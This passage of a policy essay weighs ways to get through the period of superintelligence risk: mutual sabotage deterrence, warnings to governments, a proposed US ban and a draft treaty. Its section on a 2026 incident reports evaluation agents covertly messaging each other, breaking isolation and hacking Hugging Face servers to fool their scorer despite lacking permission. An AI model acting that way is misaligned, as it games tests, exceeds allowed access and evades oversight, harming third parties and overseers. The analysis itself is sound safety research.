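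All these comparisons lack a counterfactual. Nobody can know whether French technicians would have caught Iraq diverting plutonium without the Osirak strike, or how the 1990s would have gone without sanctions. Iran's leaders might have kept the threat of a bomb in reserve for decades, or they might have built one in 2026. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear facilities are also relatively rare. States choose their targets partly because they already fear them, so a programme that speeds up after a strike might have sped up anyway. At least one case is more favourable to bombing. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another.

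## Rival states threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects

Nuclear weapons would make the United States and China hesitate to attack each other's data centres. But each might also hesitate to start an AI project that it expected the other to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which relies on this second kind of hesitation. Each state refrains from trying to dominate the others through superintelligence because it expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

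Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, proposed MAIM with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr rejects MAIM but calls it probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger that a race to superintelligence will start a war.

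### How the threats are meant to work

A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear missiles. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI, so they have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect its builders to stay in control. They also have the means to sabotage it, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide or protect. A government that foresees sabotage has much less to gain from starting such a project.

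In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) single out an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, as clearly justifying sabotage. They think this is the most plausible way for a small lead to become overwhelming, and also a plausible way for the builders to lose control.

A state worried by a rival's AI project would begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down. It also shows the rival where the limits are if the states have not agreed on them beforehand.

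Under MAIM, states should support this ladder with other measures. They should tell each other which kinds of project would provoke an attack and revise those limits as AI changes. They should let rivals check where AI chips are and inspect data centres, possibly using AI for some of the inspections. They should also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. There is a precedent for this deliberate exposure in the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's missiles.

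Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can prevent destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better. If it works, it blocks bids for dominance for as long as the threats remain credible. But every state keeps its chips, its researchers and its existing models, which are most of what it needs to build a dangerous AI later.

### Seeing a bid in time

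Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, call this kind of standoff "Threat of Sabotage". They think its stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how well they can disrupt them, and how long a breakout would take. A breakout here is a secret advance beyond the level of AI that rivals tolerate. If rivals need *d* months to notice it and *r* months to stop it, and the breakout takes *B* months, the threat works only if

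*d* + *r* < *B*.

Suppose rivals need four months to notice a recursion and then spend two months on each of three steps of the ladder. They finish after ten months, in time to stop a recursion that takes a year. If the recursion takes six months, they notice it with two months left and must skip straight to a more violent step. A gradual ladder makes war less likely but takes time, so it suits slow recursions much better than fast ones.

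Nobody knows how long a recursion would take. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that some people think it could go too fast for rivals to notice and respond, and argues that waiting until AI can do all the research leaves little margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja responded that most projections give months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. MIRI also warns that a state could approach the limit in small steps, for instance by handing AI a little more of the research each month, so that no single step seems worth a fight.

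Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a company that replaced its last human researchers with AI might look much the same from outside.

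Rivals would have to judge this from imperfect intelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that governments cannot count AI as they count planes and missiles, and that the available tests of its abilities are imprecise. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects to MAIM mainly because reliable observation is difficult.

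When real bids are rare, even an intelligence agency that detects most of them can raise more false alarms than correct ones. To use invented figures, suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a real bid in a given year, and the agency would detect 90% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm that year is 4.5% and the chance of a false one is 9.5%, so about two thirds of alarms are false. If the agency demands stronger evidence, it might cut false alarms to 1% but detect only 60% of real bids. About three quarters of its alarms are then correct, but it misses two bids in five. The mistaken American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002 shows that a false alarm can lead to war.

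Inspections could improve both figures, and under MAIM the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to attack projects it cannot see, yet it needs the threat to get the inspections that would reveal them. The only alternative might be to threaten other assets, which would look a lot like blackmail.

States already spy on each other, so they may know enough to threaten sabotage before any inspections begin. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could provide one. They also argue that wary rivals would refuse a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. A government might well prefer inspections to sabotage, but inspectors would also learn where its most important machines are, so a government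 that expects an attack anyway has a reason to keep them out.

MIRI suggests moving the limit much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the collection of too many in one place. Rivals could see these more easily and would have more time to respond. But states would have to give up some useful AI as well as the dangerous kind.

### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

A state has little reason to start an AI project if it is sure to lose it to sabotage, but it might go ahead if it expects only a delay. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a damaged model and spread their work over sites with different equipment and owners. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author had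 seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept advancing at a slower pace.

Let *s* be the chance that sabotage stops a project for good, *G* the value a government places on success, and *C* the extra cost of trying and failing. The attempt looks worthwhile if

(1 − *s*)*G* > *sC*.

If a state would gain ten times as much from success as it would lose from failure, rivals need more than a 91% chance of stopping its project to deter it. If it would gain a hundred times as much, they need more than 99%. An earlier RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr suggested that the loss from failure (*C*) might be very small, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose rivals destroy its project.

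Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats can still help if a state goes ahead. The state would have to divert money and time from research to protection, and rivals could push it towards less dangerous methods by attacking only the most dangerous ones. If it refused all inspections and ignored the early attacks, its intentions would also become clearer. These benefits would slow a bid for dominance but not prevent it.

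Whether the inequality holds also depends heavily on what leaders believe about superintelligence. A leader who expects to rule the world with it places an enormous value on *G*, while one who expects it to kill everybody places no value on *G* and needs no threat. Deterrence is therefore easiest with the leaders who least need it, although a leader who thinks both outcomes are possible might still be persuaded.

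Protection against sabotage will probably improve. Barnett and Scher ask whether rivals might eventually run out of ways to sabotage a project, since targets learn from each attack what to defend against. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a well-funded project could use many AIs to find and fix its own security flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, rivals would have only missiles left. States could agree not to protect their projects this way, but each would have to keep the agreement while fearing that others were breaking it.

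RAND's recent proposals take the opposite approach to MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry so that no rival could expect to destroy it, and to exchange pledges with China not to attack each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. It aims to get through the arrival of AGI without a disaster between states, and does not try to limit the pace of AI progress. This approach might well prevent a war over data centres, but it would not end the acute risk period and would make dangerous projects harder to stop.

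Better chips and algorithms could also let developers train dangerous AI without large data centres, which are MAIM's main targets. For this reason, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM could slow AI progress but probably not stop it permanently.

### Smaller developers

Threats of sabotage work best against projects that are large, visible and run by a government with a lot to lose. A company in a small country might be easier to coerce than China if the company needs a large data centre and the country has no nuclear weapons. A hidden group that needs few chips is much harder to stop. Sabotage can work even if the group doesn't fear it, but someone has to find the group first.

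*Superintelligence Strategy* combines MAIM with a separate nonproliferation programme to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. Barnett and Scher point out that the two conflict, because security at the leading projects has to be strong enough to keep criminals from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. Inspections could reduce this conflict by letting governments in openly while the project keeps everyone else out. But as the computing power needed for a dangerous AI falls, the nonproliferation programme has to cover ever smaller stocks of chips, and threats between great powers do little to help with that.

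### How a strike could lead to war

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that states could deter the sabotage itself. The United States said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and so never carry out its threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American policy to show that vague threats work. If the policy does work, it may protect American data centres as well as the power grid.

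A physical attack would be even more dangerous. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MAIM also requires each side to be ready to strike first, on uncertain evidence, before a rival's AI becomes strong enough to prevent the attack. Mazarr and colleagues had earlier called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Under nuclear deterrence, neither side had to shoot early, because its missiles could survive a first strike.

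Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which also aims to stop a weapon before it exists. They made that comparison in September 2025, and it looks weaker now, after a second war and months of repeated strikes.

Oscar Delaney has since tried to put numbers on the whole argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case of an American lead and gives about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, Delaney puts the chance that China will delay the American project by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States will then back down, and not risk a world war, also at 60%. Multiplying these gives

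0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

for the chance that MAIM happens and slows AI by at least six months. The same numbers imply a chance of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%, that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. That need not mean war, since the United States could keep working in protected sites. But for every three cases in which the threats succeed, there are two in which both countries have escalated and neither has given way. The estimates are one person's judgement, and Delaney notes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects a strong response.

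Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless computer research. But they think a government might risk war if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By then, the government would have little time left to escalate step by step.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates most of this danger, and that frightened states would consider sabotage even without MAIM. Those states would be more likely to misjudge each other without agreed limits, inspections and a known order of escalation. This is a good argument for discussing limits early, but a weaker one for making sabotage an official policy, because the policy itself could lead a rival to hide its projects or prepare to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum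 could not determine whether a race or a deterrence regime carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

### What the delay could lead to

Barnett and Scher rate the risks of four possible futures. In Light-Touch, private companies continue with little government interference. In a US National Project, the American government races to control AI worldwide. An "Off Switch" is governments' ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and a Halt is the decision to use it.

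| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lasting regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by supporters of a Halt. They rate mutual threats of sabotage above a national race, mainly because AI would advance more slowly, but they do not think such threats clearly lead to a world with low continuing risk from AI. Even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, both could still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

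MAIM would therefore leave the acute risk period unresolved. It would also add a recurring danger, since the threats could fail in any crisis. If they had a 5% chance of failing each year, the standoff would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Ten years might be enough for alignment research, but the rivalry could distort that research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that states would train AI to prevail over powerful enemies, which could encourage it to seek power. They add that states would probably do some of this even without MAIM.

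The safest way out of the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues envisage is for the great powers to develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision. Barnett and Scher would prefer to use the same inspections and limits to build an Off Switch. Either way, rivals would have to rely much less on threatening sabotage and more on confidence that they could detect cheating. They might also have to delete some existing models, because an AI that can automate research could let a state break out of the limits very quickly, even with few chips. Checking that nobody has kept a copy would be difficult.

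No government can begin this process until it takes superintelligence seriously enough to threaten a rival over it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no experience with superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They also think China does not yet seem determined to race towards it. This complacency may make a preventive war less likely for now, but it also makes governments less likely to prepare for the danger.

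## Warning the world and leaving the decision to governments

Governments are unlikely to restrict superintelligence until enough officials believe it is dangerous. Andrew Critch has proposed that many people and institutions should change the world's course together, starting with evidence that convinces outsiders. In a proposal on the EA Forum, a superintelligent AI would deliver the warning itself and then switch off. Both proposals leave the decision to governments and the public, so they should provoke less resistance than an attack on the world's AI chips.

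### A change of course by many institutions

Critch opposes plans for one company to shut down its rivals, but agrees that humanity needs a large change of direction. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes the result from the way people reach it. In a "pivotal process", many actors each bring about part of the change.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet would become much more secure and a network of devices could disable any computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. The devices would use electromagnetic pulses, which can destroy electronics without a nuclear explosion. If a company imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act, but if some states and companies designed the devices and others installed them in their own territory, it would be a pivotal process.

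Critch expects the process to be safer because it changes the world piece by piece. It should also be easier, since it avoids the alarm and hiring problems that come with one company's plan to attack its rivals.

Critch doesn't predict that humanity will manage the necessary coordination, and asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough. If countries build the system in pieces, a dangerous project can move to any country that hasn't installed its part.

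### A demonstration that ends with the AI switched off

The EA Forum proposal is meant for a more sudden change, in which one AI rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence. It assumes that the builders have aligned this AI.

The proposal rules out using such an AI to destroy the world's GPUs because people who lost their chips without an explanation would rebel, and the AI would have to suppress them, possibly forever.

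The alternative is a "gentle foom" ("foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence). The AI demonstrates its abilities and explains that another AI like it could kill everyone, but that regulation could prevent this. It harms nobody, tries hard not to break any laws or damage property, and then switches itself off. People decide for themselves whether to regulate AI and its hardware. The proposal is based on the expectation that people will accept restrictions they have chosen far more readily than ones an AI imposes.

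Staying within the law would limit what the AI could demonstrate. It could prove that it can take over the world's computers by actually doing it, but that would be an enormous crime. It could lawfully invent new medicines, but these might mainly persuade people to build more AI. An AI that is superhumanly good at persuasion could also find it hard to explain the danger without manipulating its audience, and then the audience would not really be making the choice.

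Switching the AI off may not remove it either. If its weights survive, a government could seize them and run it again. Even if the AI deletes them, its builders still know how they made it, and every rival has learned that superintelligence is possible. The demonstration might then set off the race it was meant to prevent. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A leader who believes this could respond to the demonstration by ordering a copy to be built.

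### Whether these plans avoid force

In the discussion below *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked Critch who would run the pulse devices and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence they would use against countries that refused monitoring, and whether AI drones would kill leaders who opposed the plan. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be open about how scary such plans are. He thinks a vague plan can easily sound less scary, and that nobody can tell whether Critch's alternative is actually less scary until Critch makes it more specific.

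Other readers found similar problems with the details. One believed that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on explosives, so the system might amount to firing missiles at suspicious computers. A false alarm about a data centre in China or Russia could then start a war. Engineers can make simple devices that are almost impossible to hack, but a monitor able to recognise rogue AI everywhere would have to be complicated and frequently updated, which would make it easier to hack.

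Yudkowsky is right that worldwide enforcement involves force, however many institutions take part. The EA Forum proposal also involves force if people choose regulation, because somebody has to stop those who break the rules. But unlike a surprise attack by a company, a process that ends in published laws would at least use the lawful, predictable force that Yudkowsky came to favour in 2026.

The more serious objection is that the process might never produce the laws. A defender of pivotal acts distinguished plans that are unlikely to cause a disaster from plans after which a disaster is unlikely. In early 2020, US regulators blocked many Covid tests, which prevented harm from faulty tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a warning that governments ignore could do no damage itself, but somebody else's AI could still destroy the world.

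### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of 2026 partly tested how governments respond to a warning. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents stuck on these tasks found that they could leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated.

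Three researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

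OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they had no permission to attack another company, but took part anyway. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but Sabin reports that the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July, engineers happened to wipe the message board when they rebuilt the package store, but the people in charge did not yet understand what it was, and the agents soon made another. If a company with its own safety researchers and monitoring tools can miss signs like these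 for weeks, a warning to governments will need to be much clearer.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. In August it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. OpenAI also expected many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If so, rules that applied only to OpenAI would do little to reduce the danger it described.

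### Investigations and a lawsuit

The METR investigation was voluntary, and OpenAI set its limits. The researchers spent six days at the company and looked mostly at the week from July 7 to July 13. That left out the message boards of May and June and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that the redactions left out nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR also admitted that, in making some decisions about wording and redactions, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

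Readers of the LessWrong post of the same title praised the investigators but criticised these terms. The investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. They also had to rely on AI to read the enormous transcripts, and mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. One reader wanted a law requiring outside investigations after serious incidents, with the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

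State officials had stronger powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California sued the company on November 16. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order the company to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

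California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of withholding details of these incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the state wins, the case could make other developers more careful, but a court order would bind only OpenAI.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

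A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such systems. People who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

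The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Read literally, this ban could cover AI already in use.

The ban depends on what an AI can do, so unlike a fixed limit on chips, it would not weaken as algorithms improved. But a developer may discover that a system is too capable only after training it. It is also unclear how the restrictions should end. The pause would end when the department had its rules ready, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, even for a system that researchers could show to be safe.

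The bill would not bind developers abroad, but it would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms may improve its chances, and Reason reported that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. However, overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

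### Trump's changing statements

Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14, according to the Associated Press. On September 22, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But on October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", and in early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

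Trump had gone from calling AI's dangers a hoax to speaking of them as real. His position on binding rules had changed much less.

None of these responses had bound all developers by early December 2026, even within the United States:

| Response | Who has to obey it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards | OpenAI, by its own choice | Pauses over, safeguards strengthened |
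| METR's investigation | Nobody | Published in August |
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI, if the state wins | Filed in November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers in the United States, if it passes | Not law |
| Trump's task force | No developer, by its creation alone | Announced in October |

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also ordered officials to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. This could affect several leading developers at once, but oversight would not necessarily stop them. In Europe, reporting rules might not cover the internal model that did most of the hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

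### How much the response can show

Four and a half months is too short to conclude that the warning failed. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, 28 months later. That is often considered fast, but the same speed could be far too slow for AI. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow more than 200-fold in 28 months.

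It is also hard to tell how much of the response the Hugging Face attack caused. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, link the bill to a series of AI-powered cyberattacks. Anthropic and Meta had also both said their models had hacked real systems during testing. In June, before the attack, Sanders had proposed a tax on the stock of large AI companies. The midterms were approaching, possible presidential candidates were publishing AI plans, and voters were increasingly worried about the environmental effects of AI. Some of these politicians would probably have proposed new rules even without the attack.

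The attack also differed from the warning in the EA Forum proposal. The agents were trying to pass a test, they didn't kill anyone, and the company explaining the danger had caused it. A superintelligence that clearly showed it could take over the world might get a much stronger response. The events of 2026 don't rule that out, but they do show that a real and widely reported loss of control can produce lawsuits, bills and a task force within months without stopping any rival developer.

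A warning can be worth giving even if it probably won't be enough. As an invented example, suppose the world has a 50% chance of survival without a warning. Suppose the warning has a 10% chance of producing good restrictions, which would raise survival to 90%, and a 20% chance of speeding up the race, which would lower it to 40%. The warning then adds 0.1 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, even though it has a 90% chance of failing to produce good restrictions.

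A warning can end the acute risk period only through the restrictions it leads to, because the warning itself doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Those restrictions have to pass the same six tests as any others. If the warning of 2026 leads only to an American law, developers in other countries could still build what the law forbids.

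## A worldwide treaty ban on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide ban on superintelligence is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Member states would be barred from building one or letting anyone in their territory build one. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter version from May 2026, keeps the same limits.

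Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a new AI will be superintelligent, so most of the draft treaty covers things inspectors can count, such as chips and the number of calculations used in training.

### Who has to join

The United States and China would start the treaty, but every country would have to join eventually. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

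The main reward for joining is access to AI chips. Members could make, buy and use them under supervision, while states outside the agreement would normally get none. This copies the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets states without nuclear weapons use nuclear power if they accept inspections. Governments could sanction states that still refused to join.

Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Under the draft, Taiwan would accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

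The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body would track chips, review training and propose changes to the limits, and any council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Other countries would be bound by the ban but have little control over it. This may be necessary to get the two leading countries to sign, but it gives the others less reason to trust the agreement.

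### Limits on training and chips

The limits on training depend on how many calculations a developer uses:

| Calculations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with exceptions for some safe uses |
| More than 10²³ on further training of a model older than the agreement | Forbidden |

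Many existing models were trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴, and by mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models under the treaty. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same number of calculations. As a precedent for a limit below current levels, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

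Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Its owners could keep the chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models, but would need approval and 14 days' notice to move them. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

At the speeds the paper assumes, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would reach 10²² calculations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, so it could break the main training limit, but only slowly. The limit on further training is easier to break, because the same chips would reach 10²³ in about 73 days. Somebody could download an open-weight model and train it further than the agreement allows without declaring any hardware, although the largest models would be awkward to train on so few chips.

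The timetable also has a gap. The draft gives states 120 days to find and declare every covered cluster, but finding the smallest ones, between 16 and 100 H100s, would take about two years, according to an appendix. A cluster near the top of that range needs about four months to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so it could finish six training runs of that size before anyone found it.

### Why the draft also restricts research

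A fixed limit on chips weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, a rate at which ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

If algorithms improved at a steady rate, governments could see the agreement weakening and respond, but a sudden new method might come with little warning. By one estimate the paper uses, the transformer cut the calculations needed 7.2-fold, which is about two years of ordinary progress. If someone made an equally good discovery during the ban, 16 undeclared chips could do the work of 115, possibly without inspectors knowing.

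An entirely different approach to AI could be worse still, because it might need far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded. Governments would probably have to rewrite the rules, and enforcing them could become much harder.

To prevent this, the draft would restrict research into more efficient ways to train general AI, training spread over many sites, better AI chips and better ways to make them. The technical body would decide which research to forbid and which to allow under supervision. States could not fund, teach or publish the forbidden research. Research on particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing diseases or discovering drugs, would stay legal if it did not make AI more generally capable.

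The technical body would also keep a list of approved techniques for training above 10²² calculations. If inspectors found an unlisted technique, that would be evidence of illegal research. The body could test models trained with 10²² to 10²⁴ calculations, and lower the limits if the models were more capable than expected.

Governments have controlled dangerous ideas before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private researcher discovers it. From 1994, an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. A similar scheme could support AI researchers who lost their jobs.

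But nuclear weapons research was mostly secret from the beginning, while universities all over the world teach AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and that millions or tens of millions know the basics. Governments might be able to keep track of 5,000 people, but they could not track millions, any of whom might have the next important idea.

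### Inspections and enforcement

At declared sites, inspectors could watch the chips in person or through cameras, measure their power and data use, and rerun some of the reported work to check the reports. Elsewhere, a state could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

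However, a challenge inspection requires the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, no state asked for one in the convention's first 25 years.

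A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council confirmed the violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up its chips or call for sanctions. These decisions would also need every council member's agreement, so the United States and China could each block a ruling against itself.

The agreement would also let any member act on its own evidence. The member could hack an illegal project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, but except in an emergency it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, and the council would review it afterwards.

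States outside the agreement, including those that had left it, could face the same attacks. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The proposal admits that enforcing this would be difficult. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

These rules might work well against a small country that depends on imported chips. Against the United States or China, enforcement would still depend on threats between nuclear powers, as it does under MAIM. The agreement would give both sides better information and clearer limits, which could make a mistaken attack less likely. But a government that saw foreign missiles hit its data centres might well retaliate even if it had promised not to.

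### What has to happen before the ban ends

The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues think alignment is probably difficult and that nobody can say how long it will take, so they want governments to be ready to wait for decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Even if someone solved alignment quickly, governments would need time to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse of AI and extreme concentrations of power.

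Some researchers hope that AI could shorten the wait by doing alignment research. The paper questions this because early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it.

Two other proposals would keep a ban in place until certain conditions were met. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan.

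| Proposal | Length | What its supporters want first |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | As long as necessary, possibly decades | Years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not fixed | Broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
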